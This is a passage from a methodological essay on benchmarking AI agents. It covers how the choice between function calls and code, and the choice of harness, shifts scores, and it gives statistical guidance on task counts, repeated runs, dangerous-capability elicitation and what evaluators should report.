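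The check of the judge models included no code, so it doesn't fill this gap. A better check would have people label a few hundred scripts from several models and compare their labels with the tracer's. If the tracer were right on 90% of 200 scripts, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. The harness could also record each operation as the libraries carry it out, which would handle loops and helper functions correctly. Array selections would need extra work, since Python performs them without calling a named image function.

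### Counting calls and pictures

The nine-part script also shows a weakness in the scoring. An agent that can't find the shop sign might divide the whole street scene into nine pictures. If one of them contains the entire sign at a readable size, the agent passes the V_true checkpoint without having located the sign. If the human solution takes one call, Overthink is 0 for the script but 4 for the same nine crops made by function call.

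Wei and colleagues argue in their defence that the agent has seen every picture, which is a good reason to say the evidence was available. But the judge looks at each picture separately and answers a specific question about it, while the agent receives all nine together and has to work out which one matters. Sending images together can make a large difference. When Shi, Gan and Jiang packed eight tiles of a drawing into one request to GPT-5.6, without making the symbols any smaller, the share of symbols it found fell from 77% to 47%.

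Cutting a picture into a grid can still be a sensible strategy. When GPT-5.6 controlled the zoom itself, it started with a regular grid of crops on several large drawings, and its agent did better overall than the researchers' fixed tiles. But V_true scores a systematic search, a lucky guess and a precise crop the same.

Both scoring rules favour code, yet function mode usually had the better V_true and Overthink scores. Correcting the rules would probably widen its lead. Accuracy doesn't depend directly on either rule, but Agentic-MME's limit on the number of interactions could affect it. If a script counts as one interaction however many operations it contains, code agents can do more work before they reach the limit.

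Reporting the number of pictures and operations alongside the number of calls would show these differences. *VTC-Bench* also traces the final answer back to the original image to see which calls contributed to it. In function mode, GPT-5.2 averaged 13.2 calls per task, of which only 2.2 contributed to the answer. Applying the same method to code would require a tracer that can identify the operations inside each script.

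## Should every model be tested through the same interface?

The answer depends on what the tester wants to measure. Suppose an agent crops the shop sign correctly but saves the picture in the wrong folder. That mistake is irrelevant to a test of image inspection, so the harness should redirect the file, as Agentic-MME's does. But it counts as a failure if the test measures how well the agent gets work done on a computer, because a colleague who opens the agreed folder won't find the picture.

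In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the ability precisely before they choose a benchmark, and to measure each component separately if the ability has several. For image tasks, that would mean testing a model's vision separately from its ability to write scripts. The guide doesn't cover tests of agents, but this advice applies to them too.

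Some problems are harder to classify. A model may find the sign but give its position on a scale from 0 to 1000 when the script needs pixels. Whether a test should count this mistake can depend on who would fix it in practice. A developer building an image tool around the model can add a conversion function in an afternoon, so the mistake is weak evidence of how useful that tool would be. If people plan to let the model work on their own files with no developer in between, nobody will fix the mistake, and the test should count it.

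### One harness for every model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, argue that researchers should compare models in one fixed harness. Every model would get the same prompt structure, memory, tool-call format, parser and environment, while each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers test different wing shapes in the same stream of air. This isolates the effect of the wing, though it doesn't reproduce real flight.

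The best argument for testing every model through the same interface is that it removes differences that have nothing to do with the models. If a model writes a stray comma in a tool call, a strict parser rejects the call and a permissive one repairs it. Two models that make the same mistake in different harnesses can therefore get different scores. A fixed harness also makes results easier to repeat, and Zhu and colleagues propose numbering each version so that nobody compares scores across versions.

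Zhu and colleagues reject products such as Claude Code as the common harness. They write that running a competitor's model there measures "how well it tolerates a stack designed for someone else's". But a neutral harness has a similar problem, because it has to use function calls, code or some mixture, and developers train their models on different formats. Fixing the interface therefore doesn't remove the interaction between model and interface. In the earlier example, model X beats model Y when both run in function mode and loses when both run in code mode. Zhu and colleagues require only that the choice be the same for every model, so their argument is no basis for preferring either result.

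The wind tunnel analogy also weakens their argument. A glider's wing and an airliner's wing perform best at very different air speeds, so which one looks better depends on the test speed. Engineers would normally choose the speed at which the aircraft will fly. A tester likewise needs a reason beyond uniformity for choosing a particular interface.

Even a fixed harness can't treat every model identically. Zhu and colleagues note that Gemini's interface rejects the keyword `additionalProperties`, which appears in the OpenAI-style schema for `get_invoice`. The harness must either drop the keyword for every model or keep separate schemas. The harness they recommend, smolagents, sensibly adapts the interface to the model by using the provider's own function-calling system if there is one and otherwise looking for JSON in the model's text.

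They accept that a controlled test is less realistic, and compare it to a written exam, in which a candidate who fails is unlikely to do well in the job. That isn't always true for interfaces. GPT-4o's low code score on BFCL, where it had one attempt at each script, would have poorly predicted its results on the map tasks, where it could repair its mistakes, though the tasks also differed.

Several benchmarks already fix the interface. MM-ToolSandBox's main leaderboard runs every model in code mode. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) has every model write Bash, the language of the Linux command line. Its 224 tasks use copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The scorer compares each service's data before and after the run, and gives no credit if the agent changed anything it shouldn't have.

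The nine models scored from 38.0 (Llama 4 Scout) to 88.1 (DeepSeek-V3.2). These scores are good evidence of which models operate these services best through Bash, but weaker evidence of which are best at office work in general, because the benchmark has no function mode. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had the fourth-highest code-mode score of 14 models on BFCL, where it wrote Python that called ready-made functions. It came eighth on this benchmark, with 49.3, when it had to write raw web requests in Bash. Its low score could come from the interface, not knowing the services, or poor planning, and testing through one interface isn't enough to tell which.

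A fixed interface also leaves open what the prompt should contain. In the main results, agents got no documentation and had to find out how each service worked. Pysklo and colleagues also ran the models with documentation for the service in question. Adding the changes they report to the main scores gives a somewhat different ranking:

| Model | Without documentation | With documentation (approximate) |
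|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Devstral 2512 | 86.0 | 88.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79.2 | 87.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.4 | 72.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 75.4 |

Kimi drops from fourth to sixth, though the change in its own score could be noise. Qwen nearly matches the leaders, and its gain is too large to be noise. Both columns are equally fair in that every model received the same treatment. A company that gives its agents documentation should use the second column.

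Documentation helped most on 13 tasks that use a part of Box introduced in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. It raised scores on those tasks by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 on the other Box tasks. Without documentation, the test partly measures whether a model's training data covered the service, which is noise if the tester wants to know how well a model learns unfamiliar tools.

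### An interface that suits each model

The strongest case for adapting the interface comes from a model that does very badly in one harness and well in others. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data, and gave partial credit for each part that an agent finished. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose, so anyone who had only the Goose score would badly underestimate the model.

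Part of the reason is that Qwen kept calling tools that Goose doesn't have. It did so 69 times in the 261 Goose runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, and all but one of those calls were to `read` or `read_file`. Goose has a shell that can read text files, and other models used it. The bad calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they can explain at most about 13 points of the 39-point gap. In other runs, Qwen made the right decisions but never wrote them into the required files.

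Whether the bad calls should count against Qwen depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know how well Qwen analyses sales data should give it a `read` function. But an agent that learns a tool is missing and doesn't switch to another has a weakness, and a test of how well agents work with unfamiliar tools should count it.

Choosing each model's harness by its score tends to inflate the result, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose a model would solve 50% of such tasks in any of the seven harnesses. With 274 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the seven will average about 54%. If the choice is only between function mode and code mode, the better score will average 51.7%. The real inflation is smaller, since hard tasks tend to be hard in every harness. Still, a developer that tries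 seven harnesses for its own model and one for a competitor's gives its own model an advantage, even if all the harnesses are equally good.

The remedy is to choose the harness on some tasks and score the model on others. Yao and colleagues chose the harness on four fifths of the tasks and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts and repeating this with 20 different splits. They kept tasks with similar marking schemes in the same part, so a harness couldn't be chosen for doing well on near-copies of the test tasks. The table shows the average gain from choosing a harness for each model instead of one for all ten. It compares the gain measured this way with the gain their full results imply if the same tasks are used for both choosing and scoring.

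| Measure | Gain on the same tasks (points) | Gain on held-out tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.1 | −0.1 to +0.1 |
| Share of tasks with full credit | 3.0 | 2.5 to 2.7 |

The gain in average score disappears on new tasks, so most of it was probably luck. The gain in fully completed tasks largely remains, and it was positive in all 20 repetitions of the held-out test, although Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once.

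The harness can still matter for Qwen even though the average gain is near zero. Qwen scores highest in OpenCode, which also has the highest average over all ten models, so testing every model in OpenCode already avoids Qwen's problem with Goose. A good shared harness may therefore provide most of the benefit of choosing one for each model. The same would be true of Agentic-MME, where all 11 models did better with function calls.

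Testers also can't assume that a developer's own harness suits its models best. On the general tasks in *Harness-Bench*, none of the three GPT-5.6 models got its highest average with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Two of them did on a separate set of 26 tasks that involve images and other media, but that set is too small to be conclusive.

### Any harness, with full disclosure

A third approach lets developers use any harness they like as long as they describe it. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a "harness card" for every published score. The card would describe the tools and their error messages, the step and time limits, how the harness shortens a long context, when it retries, what it checks before accepting an answer, what it logs and what it permits the agent to do.

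Disclosing the harness doesn't penalise anyone for building a better one, and it prevents some bad comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. A reader who knows which harness produced each score won't compare the 55.4% with another model's score in the standard harness. But the reader still doesn't know what the other model would have scored in Claude Code, which a fair comparison with the 55.4% would require.

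Zhang and colleagues want researchers to test every model in one fixed harness or to run every model in every harness. They concede that disclosing the harness may not be enough to stop developers from picking the one in which their model scores best. Their own experiment shows why the second option is useful. They ran three models on 100 software issues, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had neither retries nor context compression. The improved one added both, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

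| Model, issues solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model comes first in each harness, so three developers could each truthfully publish a result in which their model leads. But all three leads are small and could be due to chance. Kimi's lead in the improved harness is one success in 200 attempts.

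Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance in scores as changing the model, and they conclude that harnesses often matter more than models on long tasks. But they chose models with similar scores and harnesses that differed greatly, which makes a high ratio likely. A weak harness can lower a model's score by more than the difference between close competitors, but the ratio doesn't measure how much harnesses matter in general.

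### Tests for dangerous abilities

Safety evaluators often want to know whether a model can do something at all, such as find a serious security flaw or help someone make a weapon. In these tests, a poor interface can make a dangerous model look safe. One confirmed success shows that a model can do the task, but a failure in one interface is much weaker evidence that it can't, since a determined user could try another.

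An evaluator who saw only GPT-5.2's results in Agentic-MME's code mode, where the model seldom wrote image-processing code, might have made the harmless mistake of concluding that it could hardly edit pictures.

Official guidance from 2025 and 2026 supports seeking each model's strongest result. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute calls for tests of models "at the upper limit of their abilities". Elicitation means drawing out a trained model's abilities, for example with better prompts, a command line, a Python interpreter, an agent harness or several attempts at each task. The institute says research has found improvements from elicitation comparable to using 5 to 20 times as much computing power in training. The protocol's checklist covers fixing obvious failures and making sure models use external tools properly.

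The International Network's guide distinguishes how evaluators obtain a model's answers from how they score them. Scoring should be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a poor result from a prompt that doesn't suit the model is weak evidence of its ability. The same reasoning applies to the choice between function calls and code. The guide refers evaluators to other documents for the design of harnesses and sandboxes, including a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

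The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires companies that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation, and its examples include adapting the harness and the tools, according to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The institute's summary also lists methods that companies reported using, including flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting a success if any of five attempts works.

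The code also requires elicitation to match the abilities of potential misusers. The strongest possible interface isn't always the relevant one, because an expert team with its own harness can do things that a novice with a chat app can't. The AI Security Institute also notes that misusers differ in skill, knowledge and computing power. An evaluator can test the chat app to estimate the risk from novices, but needs to test the stronger set-up before ruling out the risk from experts.

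Testing a model in a single harness can understate its ability. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses on questions that require web research, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points between harnesses when Starace excluded runs affected by a software bug, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results didn't support this. The harness in which Opus did worst had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

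More elaborate harnesses don't necessarily improve a model's performance. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete about half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two products with METR's own general harnesses. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of random resamples of the data. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's more complex harness in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus's token budget in Claude Code hardly changed the result.

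METR also found preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 does better with the simple loop and GPT-5 with the complex harness. If that holds up, testing both models in only one of these would understate what one model can do. Uneven tuning effort causes the same problem. Starace notes that METR treats its published estimates as reasonable lower bounds, and that it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the rest. Outside evaluators may also depend on what a developer tells them. METR based its risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the resources available to the model.

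Taking the best result from several interfaces inflates success rates in safety tests too. The error is at least on the cautious side, and it matters little when one verified success is enough to answer the question. It matters more when a company's safety rules depend on whether a model exceeds a particular score. In that case, the evaluator can choose the interface using practice tasks and then measure the success rate on new ones.

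### Which rule fits which purpose

Whether the interaction between model and interface is a problem depends on who will use the score. A company that has already built its product around function calls wants the score to include the interaction, because its customers will experience it. A researcher who wants to know which model sees small details best doesn't want the interface to affect the ranking.

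| Purpose | Interface to use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for an existing product | That product's interface, for every model | The ranking may not hold in other products |
| Comparing finished agents | Each agent's own harness | The score belongs to the whole agent, not the model |
| Comparing how well models inspect images | Both modes for every model, with file handling done by the harness | The modes may give different rankings |
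| Measuring progress over several years | One numbered version of one harness | It may gradually become a poor fit for newer models |
| Ruling out a dangerous ability | The strongest of several, for each model | The evaluator may miss a better one |

Evaluators need to disclose the interface in every row, since readers can't otherwise tell which of these questions they can use a score to answer. General leaderboards are the hardest case because people use them for several purposes. A single interface is defensible there if it resembles the one most users will have. Otherwise, running every model in both modes and reporting both scores is fairer than picking one mode. Reporting only each model's better score can reward a lucky result.

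## How should a comparison of the two modes be designed and reported?

Running every model in both modes measures the gap but doesn't identify its cause. Adding two more conditions on the same tasks would separate the effect of the notation from that of the ready-made operations. The design below combines parts of published studies, but none of the comparisons described so far ran all four conditions.

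### Four conditions on the same tasks

| Condition | How the agent works on images | Closest published example |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls | Structured calls to 13 image functions | Function mode of Wei and colleagues |
| Code over shared functions | Scripts that call the same 13 functions | Code mode of Patel and colleagues, with text functions |
| Free-form code | Scripts that use libraries such as Pillow and OpenCV | Code mode of Wei and colleagues |
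| Free choice | Any of the above | Function mode of Ma and colleagues, which includes `execute_code` |

The first two conditions offer the same image operations, so a gap between them comes from syntax and from composition, the ability to combine several calls in one script. To keep other differences out, the harness has to block image libraries in the second condition, or agents could write their own crop operation. It also has to give function agents a calculator. A tester can separate syntax from composition by adding a version that allows only one call per script. Any gap that remains in that version is mostly due to syntax.

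Agents in the second and third conditions both write Python, but only those in the second have ready-made operations. A free-form agent has to convert coordinates and save files itself, which can lower its score, but it can also measure grout lines, which no function does. If annotators label in advance the tasks that need an operation the functions don't provide, the score gap on the remaining tasks measures the effect of the extra work.

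The two contrasts add up to the gap that Wei and colleagues measured. Suppose two models get these invented scores:

| Model | Function calls | Code over shared functions | Free-form code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 58 | 50 |
| Second | 56 | 51 | 50 |

Both agents score 6 points lower with free-form code than with function calls. The first gains 2 points from writing scripts but loses 8 when the ready-made operations are removed, so a developer could help it by supplying a function library. The second loses 5 points when it has to write scripts and only 1 more without the ready-made operations, so a library would hardly help.

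Letting the model choose between writing code and calling functions tests whether it picks a suitable mode. If it scores lower than with function calls alone, either it chose badly or the longer prompt, which has to describe both modes, hurt its performance. To help distinguish these explanations, the log has to record which mode the model used on each task.

Web search should stay a function call in all four conditions. Agents should also submit scripts through an ordinary function call, so that they don't have to switch formats. The tester should run the conditions in random order over the same days, since hosted models and web pages change.

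Each run needs a clean copy of the files. Yang and colleagues found that an ordinary reset left behind files from an earlier condition, so their harness rebuilt the file system each time. In an image test, a leftover `transformed_image_1.png` could give the next agent the correct crop.

### Checks before testing any model

The most useful check is to replay the human reference solutions through each mode. Agentic-MME has 418 of these, containing 899 tool calls. A programmer would translate each solution into function calls, a script that uses the shared functions, and a free-form script, then run all three through the harness as if a model had written them. Every version should get full marks for the answer and for each checkpoint. If the petrol station solution passes both visual checkpoints with function calls but only one with code, the fault is in the harness.

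Some solutions can't pass in every mode. The tile count, for example, has no function-mode version, so the tester should list it as an exception before seeing any model's score.

Published benchmarks already use similar checks within a single condition. Yang and colleagues require the grader to give full marks to the reference output of each of their 93 computation tasks, and they rerun this check automatically whenever the code changes. Ma and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 Opus the expected result and the list of tools for each of 300 scenarios. It couldn't complete some of them, so they corrected about 50 and removed 42. They warn that using Opus as the filter may favour Claude models, a problem that replaying human solutions avoids.

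Wrong solutions are worth replaying too. For example, a crop of the sky should fail in every mode. Replaying the same crop written in Pillow, NumPy and OpenCV would also test the tracer, which should count all three as a crop.

Replays miss differences that affect only a model, so the tester should check these separately:

| What to compare | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Image resolution | Record the width and height of every picture the harness sends to the model, including crops |
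| Libraries | Import every library named in the prompt and record its version |
| Time and turn limits | Confirm that the longest reference solution fits easily in every mode |
| Error messages | Make the same mistake in each mode and compare what comes back |

Matching error messages between the two modes probably takes the most work. If a crop box extends past the edge of the picture, a function may reject it with a clear explanation. In code mode, Pillow fills the missing area with black and NumPy cuts the box short, both without an error. The tester can add a warning to code mode or remove the explanation from function mode, as long as agents get the same information in both.

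### How many tasks are enough?

Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.3% with function calls and 49.5% with code on Agentic-MME's 418 tasks. The standard error of this 6.8-point gap depends on whether the calculation uses the fact that both runs had the same tasks:

```text
independent runs:  SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]
paired by task:    SE = √[ (d − g²)/n ]
```

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n is the number of tasks, g is the gap, and d is the share of tasks that the agent solves in only one mode. With independent runs, the standard error is 3.4 points, and the 95% interval barely excludes zero.

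Pairing helps because tasks that the agent solves in both modes, or in neither, contribute nothing to the gap. Suppose 20% of the tasks change outcome. The scores would then fit these counts:

| | Solved with code | Failed with code |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with functions | 179 | 56 |
| Failed with functions | 28 | 155 |

The gap is 56 − 28 = 28 tasks, and its standard error falls to 2.2 points. But the 20% is an assumption, because Wei and colleagues' paper gives only totals, and calculating the real share requires each task's result in both modes.

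The same share determines how many tasks a new test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of g at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

```text
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²
```

| Tasks that change outcome | Standard error of the 6.8-point gap | 95% interval | Tasks needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.8 to 9.8 | 860 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 2.6 to 11.0 | 1,740 |
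| 30% | 2.7 | 1.6 to 12.0 | 2,610 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 0.1 to 13.5 | 4,350 |

The last row matches the calculation for independent runs, which in effect assumes that half the tasks change outcome, almost certainly too many. Yang and colleagues ran each of three tool sets three times and took the majority result, and the tool sets disagreed on 1% to 9% of tasks. On 5% to 26% of tasks, the nine attempts did not all have the same outcome. All of those agents could run code in every condition, so the two image modes may well disagree more often.

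Testing whether two models respond differently to the modes takes about twice as many tasks as testing one model's gap between modes, because both models' gaps are uncertain. If each model's result differs between modes on 20% of tasks, the difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about 3.1 points on 418 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's gap is 2.6 points wider than GPT-5-mini's, which could easily be chance. Kimi K2.5's is 8.7 points wider than Qwen3-VL-8B's, or 2.8 standard errors, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because these are the widest and narrowest gaps among 11 models. A tester should therefore name the main comparisons in advance.

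### Repeated runs

Each task in Agentic-MME took over 10 person-hours to annotate. Expanding the benchmark from 418 to 1,740 tasks would take more than 13,000 person-hours, so running the existing tasks several times is usually cheaper.

Single runs of agents are noisy. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at software tasks from three models in two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, so repeated runs are needed at that setting too.

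*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of tasks from noise in a model's answers. In paired comparisons, the noise in the answers is usually larger, and testers can reduce it by averaging repeated runs.

If two thirds of the variance in Gemini's paired result came from run noise, three runs per mode would lower the standard error from 2.2 to 1.6 points. The smallest gap that 418 tasks could detect with 80% power would fall from about 6.1 to 4.5 points. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 965 tasks instead of 1,740. It would still take nearly 600 tasks with unlimited runs, because repetition doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks.

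Yang and colleagues average the three runs of each of their 418 tasks, then compare the averages between conditions. A common mistake is to treat the runs as 1,254 separate tasks, which would give a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 1.6.

Three runs of all four conditions come to 5,016 attempts per model. A tester who can't run that many for every model could test all models with function calls and free-form code, and add the other two conditions only for models with a large gap between the first two.

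### Why more tasks don't remove the effect of the harness

If the special tags around scripts make GPT-5.2 less likely to edit images, expanding the test from 418 to 1,740 tasks would measure that distortion more precisely but would not reduce it.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much this matters in practice. They analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks and calculated a reliability from 0 to 1, which measures how well a ranking would hold up under new tasks and harnesses. For models, the formula is:

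```text
reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + R/(t × h))
```

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, MT and MH are the variances of the models' interactions with tasks and with harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. In a test with t tasks and h harnesses, adding tasks shrinks MT/t and R/(t × h) towards zero but doesn't change MH/h. If M is 4 and MH is 2, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with one harness, however many tasks there are. The limit is 0.80 with two harnesses and 0.89 with four.

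On the nine benchmarks with the most data, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994, because the fit between model and harness is then part of what is being measured.

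These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses and many combinations were missing. For example, Hardy and colleagues put the expected agreement between two harnesses on the Online-Mind2Web ranking at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The limit on what adding tasks can achieve doesn't depend on these estimates, because it follows from the formula whenever some models suit some harnesses better than others.

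A comparison of modes should therefore include at least two versions of each mode, such as a second prompt or a different way to submit scripts. If function calls do better in both versions, the result is much less likely to be due to one prompt or parser. Zhang and colleagues similarly set a minimum of two models in two harnesses, with the tasks, stopping rules and scoring held constant.

Using several benchmarks also helps if the aim is to rank models across many kinds of work. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine with the same total number of tasks. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each of the nine would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with over $47,000 for the full set. But that sample would be far too small to detect a small gap between two modes.

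### What to publish

The main result should be a table with every model in every mode. Reporting only each model's best mode can mislead readers, as these invented scores show:

| Model | Function calls | Code | Best mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| B | 58 | 57 | 58 |
| C | 45 | 59 | 59 |

In the last column, A comes first and B last. But a company that chose A for a product that uses code would get a model that scores 48 instead of one that scores 59. B is within 2 points of the leader in both modes and has the highest average, so it is the safest choice for anyone who hasn't chosen an interface.

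Reporting a model's best run hides differences in the same way. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, Opus and Qwen both reached 0.80 in their best attempt at an expense task, but Qwen's results varied so much between attempts that its best score was a poor guide to its usual performance.

The rest of the report should let readers check the scores and repeat the test:

- the number of runs, the intervals, and the result of every task in every mode
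- failures caused by the interface, counted separately for each model and mode
- tokens, money, time and calls, including those of failed runs
- the complete prompts and function schemas
- the rules for reading the model's output, including which errors the parser repairs
- every adjustment for an individual model, with results from a sample of tasks without it
- the exact model versions, library versions, limits and test dates

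Interface failures include scripts that don't run, calls that the schema rejects and pictures that the harness can't find. They should stay in the main score, since dropping them could leave a model scored only on its easier tasks. A separate count of these failures shows how many points a better interface might recover. In Patel and colleagues' test, code trailed function calls by an average of 14.1 points on requests that need several independent calls. Patel and colleagues attribute part of this gap to broken line breaks and report that it narrows when the three affected models are excluded, but they don't say how large the remaining gap is. A count of broken scripts would have made their explanation easier to check.

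Zhang and colleagues propose a similar measure, the share of a model's outputs that the harness can parse without intervening. For code, the tester could also report the share of scripts that run without an error.

Harness failures, such as a sandbox that doesn't start, shouldn't count against the model. Yang and colleagues exclude them. In a paired comparison, the tester should rerun the affected task or drop it from every condition.

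The modes can differ in running time even when their accuracy is the same. On Patel and colleagues' chains of calls, GPT-5 scored 92.3% in both modes but took 2.8 times as long with code as with function calling. The other 13 models were faster with code, and most took roughly half the time.

Cost also depends on how often an agent fails. Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code cost 14.4% more on software issues with only `execute_code`, but 4.1% more when they counted only the issues it usually solved with every tool set. Neither increase is statistically significant, but the drop suggests that much of the extra cost came from failed attempts. Token counts are useful alongside prices because the same test can cost different amounts depending on the order of the runs. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and Yang and colleagues found no documented way to turn this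 off.

*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) shows a simple way to report parser rules. It lists each model's function-calling mode, tool-call parser and reasoning parser. The researchers also disclose that they couldn't find the tool-call format for the Velvet models, which were reportedly trained in tool use, so readers know that a low score for those models might come from the parser.
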